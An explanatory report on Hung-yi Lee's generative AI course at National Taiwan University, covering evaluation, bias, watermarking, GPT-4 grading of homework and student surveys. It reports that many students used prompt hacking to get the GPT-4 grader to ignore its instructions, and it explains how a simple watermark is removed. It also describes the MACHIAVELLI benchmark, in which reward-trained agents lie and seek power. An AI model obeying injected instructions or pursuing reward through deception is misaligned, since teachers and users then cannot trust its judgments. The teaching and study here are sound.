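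Companies can also exploit a ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Chatbot Arena had let some companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. Arena rankings are still useful for spotting large differences, but a narrow lead is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

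Lee told his students not to trust benchmarks completely, because models may have been trained on the questions. He illustrated this with the Sally–Anne test, which psychologists use to check whether children understand that other people can hold false beliefs. Sally puts an object away and leaves, Anne moves it, and the child has to say where Sally will look. Lee pointed out that he had copied his version from the internet, so it could also have been in a model's training data.

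### Four safety questions

Lee organised his safety material around four questions: what to do when models make mistakes, whether models are biased, whether a text came from a model, and whether people can deceive models. For mistakes, he suggested checking the output before it reaches the user, which he compared to mending the pen after the sheep have escaped. Google's Gemini, for example, could mark which of its statements had support on the web.

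A more systematic method, FActScore, splits a text into individual claims and calculates the share that a reliable source supports. A biography with 15 supported claims out of 20 scores 75%. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024), Chiang and Lee found that a text can score well even when it combines true claims about different people with the same name. "Michael Jordan taught at Berkeley. He also won six NBA titles" would pass a claim-by-claim check, because each sentence is true of a different Michael Jordan. They proposed a revised score, D-FActScore, to address this problem.

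To test for bias, you change one detail of a prompt and compare the replies. In Lee's example, one user writes "my boyfriend keeps ignoring me" and another writes "my girlfriend keeps ignoring me". The first user gets a reply that the boyfriend is really mean, and the second gets a reply that it's nothing. A program scores the sentiment of each reply, and the gap between the scores measures the bias. Replies vary by chance, so a serious test needs many pairs and repeated runs. Lee also described training a second model to find inputs that make the gap as large as possible.

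He used a 2024 Bloomberg investigation to show that this could matter in hiring. The reporters gave GPT-3.5 equally qualified CVs with different names and asked it to rank them. For a software engineering job, it ranked CVs with names typical of Black women first only 11% of the time, 36% less often than those of the group it favoured most.

Lee warned that it was not easy to train a classifier to tell whether a person or a model wrote a text. It is more feasible to estimate how much AI writing there is in a large collection. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang et al., 2024) did this for reviews of papers at AI conferences, using words that had suddenly become common. It estimated that models had written or substantially altered between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text.

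A developer can make AI-generated text easier to detect by adding a watermark, a hidden pattern in the model's choice of tokens. In Lee's simplified version, the developer divides all tokens into a green group and a red group, then nudges the model slightly towards green tokens in odd-numbered positions and red tokens in even-numbered ones. Readers won't notice, but a program with a list of the groups can count how many tokens match the pattern.

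For example, if the two groups are equally common, each token in a text without a watermark has a 50% chance of matching. In 100 tokens, we therefore expect about 50 matches, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. A text with 75 matches is five standard deviations above that. If the tokens are independent, this happens by chance less than once in three million texts, so 75 matches are strong evidence of a watermark. Short texts are much harder to judge, because 8 or more matches out of 10 occur by chance about 5% of the time.

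The simplified version is also easy to break. If someone deletes one word in the middle of the text, every later token switches between odd and even positions. The first half still has about 37 matches, but the second half now has only about 12, so the total falls back to roughly 50. Lee said that real methods were more complicated. In one he cited, the groups depend on the preceding token, so a deletion affects only the matches near it. Rewriting the whole text can still remove the watermark, and watermarking can't identify text from a model whose developer never added one.

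Lee covered the fourth question in a separate lecture on how people can word a request so that a model ignores its instructions or reveals things it should not.

In Assignment 8, according to Chiang and colleagues, students gave two models prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements about minority groups, and had the GPT-4 grader rate the toxicity of the replies. The models were Llama-2-7b and Tulu-2-7b-dpo, a version of Llama 2 with further fine-tuning and preference training. Comparing them let students see whether the kind of training they had done in Assignments 5 and 6 could also make a model less harmful. However, the results depended on GPT-4's ratings, and large models' judgments about which replies are harmful agree only moderately with people's.

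Lee said that this material mainly pointed out problems, and he referred students to the cited papers for solutions. He also set aside the question of which biases developers ought to correct for the sake of fairness. That leaves out a difficult part of the subject, because you can't tell from a difference between two replies which one is better, or whether the two users should get the same one.

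None of the four questions is about people losing control of AI, using it to cause a catastrophe, or regulating it. Lee came closer to the subject of losing control in his evaluation slides, where he asked whether a model would use any means to reach its goal. He introduced MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text adventure games that records how often a player lies, harms others or seeks power while pursuing points. In tests, agents trained only to score highly tended to behave worse. Steering agents towards ethical choices could reduce the harm, but usually lowered their scores.

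## GPT-4 as the grader, and how the course was received

With 1,028 students and ten assignments, Lee's team had more than 10,000 pieces of homework to mark, and many were essays or reports that a simple marking program can't handle. Chiang, Lee and colleagues used GPT-4 to mark six of the ten assignments and other automatic methods for the rest, and they announced this during enrolment. Students could write their homework with AI, so in much of the course one model marked another's output.

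### How the grader worked

The grader was an ordinary GPT-4 model with a grading prompt that was built like Lee's prompt for sorting news articles. The grading prompt described the task, the criteria, the range of scores and the format of the reply, and left a space for the student's homework.

In Assignment 2, students used tools such as ChatGPT and Gemini to write two essays, one in English on whether AI will eventually replace humans in most areas of work, and one in Chinese on 縫隙的聯想 (roughly, "what gaps bring to mind"), a topic from that year's university entrance exam. For the English essay, ideas and analysis counted for 30% of the score, development and support for 30%, organisation for 20% and language for 20%. The grading prompt also contained a bad sample essay and an average one. GPT-4 had to assess the essay before scoring it, because earlier research had found that this brings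 a model's scores closer to those of human judges. It then had to write "Final score:" and a number out of ten, so that a program could find the number in a long reply.

For example, an essay that deserves 8 for ideas, 7 for support, 9 for organisation and 8 for language should get 0.3 × 8 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.2 × 9 + 0.2 × 8 = 7.9. But GPT-4 produced the total by word chain, like the rest of its reply, and no program calculated it, so the total could be inconsistent with the analysis above it.

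For some assignments, GPT-4 had a text to check students' work against. In Assignment 9, students transcribed a seven-minute talk with Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, and summarised the transcript with ChatGPT. GPT-4 could then compare the summary with the full transcript. For the report on preference training, the grading prompt included reference answers. An essay about the future of work has no reference answer, so its score depended much more on GPT-4's judgment.

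### Letting students choose their score

The team published the grading prompts and put the grader on DaVinci, a MediaTek platform. Students pasted in their work and read the evaluation. They could then revise the work or rerun the grader without changing anything. They handed in whichever evaluation they liked best, and its score became their mark.

Each run cost between $0.05 and $0.09, and MediaTek gave every student $0.50 a day. Over a two-week assignment, that was $7, enough for about 78 runs at the higher price, which the team rounded to 80. Students who waited until the last evening had only that day's allowance, enough for five to ten runs.

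Marking every submission once would have cost at most 1,028 × $0.09 ≈ $93 per assignment, but if every student had used the full free quota, the cost would have been about $7,200. Few courses have a sponsor willing to pay that. The team noted that teachers could avoid this cost from May 2024, when OpenAI began giving all users some free access to GPT-4o.

Chiang and colleagues let students choose their own score partly to limit complaints. If the teachers ran the grader and announced the results, some scores would be wrong, and human assistants would have to deal with complaints from a class of more than a thousand. Scores also vary from run to run, so a student who got 9 in a test run might get 8 officially.

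The disadvantage is that students can get a higher score by chance if they run the grader repeatedly. Suppose GPT-4 gives a certain essay 9 in one run out of ten and a lower score in the others. A student who runs the grader once has a 10% chance of a 9, but a student who runs it ten times has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% chance of at least one 9.

NTU Highlights presented AI grading as a way to ease the burden on teachers and assistants. It probably saved a lot of marking, but the course still needed many people. Lee thanks 38 of them by name in his opening slides, next to the teaching assistants' email address, and Chiang and colleagues credit the assistants with designing the assignments and helping students. Neither the article nor the paper includes an estimate of how many hours the grader saved.

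### What students thought of the grader

At the end of the semester, the team surveyed the students, who got credit for submitting the survey regardless of their answers. The students rated several ways of using a GPT-4 grader on a scale from completely unacceptable to completely acceptable, and 838 agreed to share their responses.

| Arrangement | Students' view |
|---|---|
| Students see neither the prompt nor the grader | Over half of EECS students and about 47% of Liberal Arts students rejected it |
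| Students pay to test their work, and the teachers' run counts | Over 66% in both colleges rejected it |
| Students test their work for free, and the teachers' run counts | 74% to 78% accepted it |
| The same, but students can't dispute the score | Over half rejected it |
| Students test their work for free and choose the score | The most accepted; the course used this one |

Students liked having to pay to use the grader even less than having no access to it. The team attributes this to classmates with money being able to keep testing and improving their work while others could not. The popularity of the arrangement the course used is less informative, because students had just benefited from it for a semester.

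About 51% of respondents had received an evaluation in the wrong format, so the program could not read the score and they had to run the grader again. About 22% had received scores they thought were too low because GPT-4 did not follow the criteria. In the Tang-poem assignment, for example, it sometimes misunderstood the poems' rhythm and form. Another 12% admitted receiving scores that were too high.

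About 150 students complained in the comments that the same work got different scores. One compared the grader to a slot machine, while another pointed out that human markers are inconsistent too. The team could have removed nearly all the variation by making GPT-4 always pick the most probable token. But this would have made the complaint about format much worse, because an evaluation in the wrong format would have come out the same way every time and the student could never have got a score.

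Some students revised their work as the grader suggested but got similar feedback again or no higher score. This matters more for teaching than a format error, because instant feedback was supposed to be one of the system's benefits.

Chiang and colleagues concede that their sample is biased. Everyone in the class had enrolled knowing that AI would grade them, and a course on generative AI attracts people who like the technology. The survey is good evidence of which arrangements these students preferred, but it gives little reason to think that three quarters of students in, say, a history course would accept AI grading.

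### Prompt hacking

The team also asked whether students had tried prompt hacking (getting the grader to ignore its instructions). About 47% admitted trying it at least once to get a higher score. The rate was 51% among EECS students and 27% among Liberal Arts students. Students tried it on all six assignments, most often on the essays in Assignment 2, where 44% did so.

The teachers had not banned attempts to fool the grader, because they considered the weakness of such graders an important topic in the course. However, they had not expected so many attempts. They made the grading prompt more resistant for Assignment 9, but students reported that the new version was still easy to fool.

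Detecting the attempts afterwards was easier. The team gave GPT-4 each student's essay, the criteria and the original evaluation, and asked whether the student had tried to manipulate the grader. It flagged about 44% of the students in Assignment 2, the same share as in the survey. The match is encouraging, but it does not prove that GPT-4 flagged the right students, because the total would have been the same if it had missed 50 hackers and accused 50 honest students.

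The team left the scores unchanged, so some students kept high marks for work that did not deserve them. The team had not told students about the second check, and thought that marking them by a hidden procedure would cause resentment. Publishing the check would have helped students learn to fool it too.

The paper gives teachers five pieces of advice:

- Show students the grading prompt.
- Give everyone free access to the grader.
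- If the teachers' run counts, let students dispute the result.
- Prepare for prompt hacking and make the rules about it clear.
- Check whether the model can grade the task at all, since GPT-4 could not handle some of the assignments.

### A stricter system in Ljubljana

In *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models*, Poličar, Curk and colleagues (2025) describe nearly the opposite design, which they used in a bioinformatics course at the University of Ljubljana in the 2024/25 winter semester. They kept the grading prompts hidden and graded each answer once, after the deadline. Students could ask a person to review any result. The 119 students answered up to 36 written questions on topics such as the analysis of the virus that causes COVID-19.

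The researchers assigned each answer at random to a human assistant or one of six models, and students did not know which had marked it. The prompts contained a correct answer, a detailed list of criteria and up to ten examples that assistants had already marked. This let the researchers measure how well the models agreed with human markers on the same work, which Chiang and colleagues did not report. Five of the six models agreed with the assistants on roughly 85% to 90% of the criteria, and the smallest, with 8 billion parameters, agreed on 75%.

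Even with 88% accuracy, a model would get all four criteria right on only about 60% of questions that had four (0.88⁴), if errors on different criteria were independent. The option of a human review therefore matters. Students rated the models' comments about as highly as the assistants', and slightly higher when the student's answer was correct. One possible reason is that the assistants tended to write just "ok" beside a correct answer, while the models explained why it was correct.

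Poličar and colleagues saw no prompt hacking all semester. They had included warnings against it in their prompts, but they thought students might also have held back because a person could read their answers. Students also couldn't see the prompts and had only one attempt, which probably helped because they had no chance to experiment. We can't tell which of these differences mattered most, and bioinformatics students may have been less curious about fooling a language model than people who had signed up to study one.

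### Who took the course

Of the 838 students who answered the survey, 494 (59%) had already taken a course in machine learning or a related subject, or watched one online, though Lee had told students that this could be their first AI course. The result fits the makeup of the class, about 80% of which came from EECS.

The other 344 respondents were the beginners he had in mind. Chiang and colleagues report that, before the course, these students were about as willing to accept AI grading as their more experienced classmates. The 143 Liberal Arts respondents also had broadly similar views to the EECS students about which arrangements were fair.

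### Learners and teachers elsewhere

The lectures reached people outside the university. shawn1251, the YouTube viewer whose notes cover the whole series, called the course easy to understand and very helpful for learning the concepts, but had no time for the exercises. This was probably common among online viewers, who had no deadlines or marks. Those who skipped the homework would miss the "experience" Lee wanted it to provide.

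Another learner's notes, *生成式人工智慧課導論學習筆記 - 2*, appeared in September 2024. They record Lee's hope that the material would stay useful for years, perhaps for life. Notes like these are some evidence that the lectures were clear, since the writers could explain the ideas in their own words. But people who disliked the first two videos are unlikely to have written notes on the next sixteen, so the notes probably overrepresent learners who liked the course.

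Another teacher, 賴秋琳 of National Taichung University of Education, credited Lee's 2024 slides for a chart in her own teaching material. The chart relates AI, machine learning, deep learning and generative AI, presenting AI as the goal and machine learning as a means of reaching it. The borrowing is small, but because she chose it herself, it is better evidence of how the course was received than an advertisement for the course would be.

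In November 2024, Tsinghua University's electronic engineering department in Beijing invited Lee to give a talk on the course. The university advertised the talk with a title that mentioned the thousand students and the AI grading, and said Lee would describe the students' creative attempts at prompt hacking. By then, the grading experiment was one of the main things that drew other academics to the course.

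### The 2025 course

In autumn 2025, Lee taught a successor, *Introduction to Generative Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, through the Taiwan Artificial Intelligence College Alliance (TAICA), which the Ministry of Education funds. 陳宜欣 of National Tsing Hua University explained in a briefing that the alliance lets students take AI courses at other universities when their own offers few.

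Lee's syllabus for the partner universities set the class size at 2,080, with 1,000 places for NTU and 20 for each partner, which leaves room for 54 partners. It strongly recommended the 2024 videos as preparation, describing them as lively and suitable for watching over a meal, on the way to work or during exercise. Tunghai University's listing, which showed 18 students enrolled, uses the same words. Lee or his team probably wrote them, so they are evidence that he still thought the videos worth watching, but not of Tunghai's opinion.

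The enrolment rules are better evidence of demand. National Taiwan University set aside 50 places for a draw among people who had failed to get into either the 2024 course or Lee's spring 2025 machine learning course. Evidently more people wanted to take these courses than could get in, though the rule does not show how many applied for each.

AI grading continued, but students now had to accept that AI would mark their work and might make mistakes, and the teachers promised a way to appeal. This is closer to the arrangement in Ljubljana and follows the 2024 team's advice about disputes.

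The lectures fell into two halves, one on understanding existing models and one on training your own:

| Lecture | Topic in autumn 2025 |
|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles of generative AI |
| 2 | Context engineering and AI agents |
| 3 | How generative AI works inside |
| 4 | How to evaluate generative AI |
| 5 | Basic concepts of machine learning |
| 6 | Basic concepts of deep learning |
| 7 | How developers train generative AI |
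| 8 | Post-training (the stages after pre-training) |
| 9 | How generative AI produces images |
| 10 | How generative AI listens and speaks |

Interpretability and evaluation each kept a lecture, and speech returned after dropping out of the 2024 recordings. No title mentions safety, which had its own lecture and assignment in 2024. This suggests that safety had become less prominent, though Lee may not have dropped it entirely, since he could have covered bias or false statements under evaluation.

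The new course was also harder for beginners. All ten assignments used Python, which the course did not teach. Students who could not program were told to expect at least 6 points out of 10 if they followed the teaching assistants' instructions.

### Back to machine learning

Lee's original Machine Learning course, which had banned pre-trained models from the homework in 2023, also changed. The first two assignments in National Taiwan University's *Machine Learning 2025 Spring* (2025) were about AI agents, and students didn't train a Transformer until the fourth. This order was now close to Lee's advice to the student with the start-up.

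National Taiwan University's *Machine Learning 2026 Spring* (2026) began with Lee taking apart OpenClaw, an AI agent, to explain how agents work. Later lectures covered how models correct their own mistakes and improve themselves, and one part dealt with how agents affect academic research. Again no lecture had safety in its title, but the first assignment was about defending a language model against malicious instructions. The assignment may owe something to the 2024 course, in which students attacked the grader on their own initiative, although agents that read emails and web pages are reason enough to teach it.

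The 2026 class was to have about 700 students, and an AI assistant still marked some of the assignments, according to National Taiwan University.

Lee does not appear in the alliance's programme for autumn 2026. National University of Tainan's *臺灣大專校院人工智慧學程聯盟115-1學期主導課程* (2026) lists ten shared courses, including one by 蔡炎龍 of National Chengchi University on generating text and images. The list covers only shared courses, so Lee may be teaching others at NTU. For one of the ten, on how people interact with AI, the list recommends first taking 生成式人工智慧導論 ("Introduction to Generative AI"), but it does not name that course's teacher.
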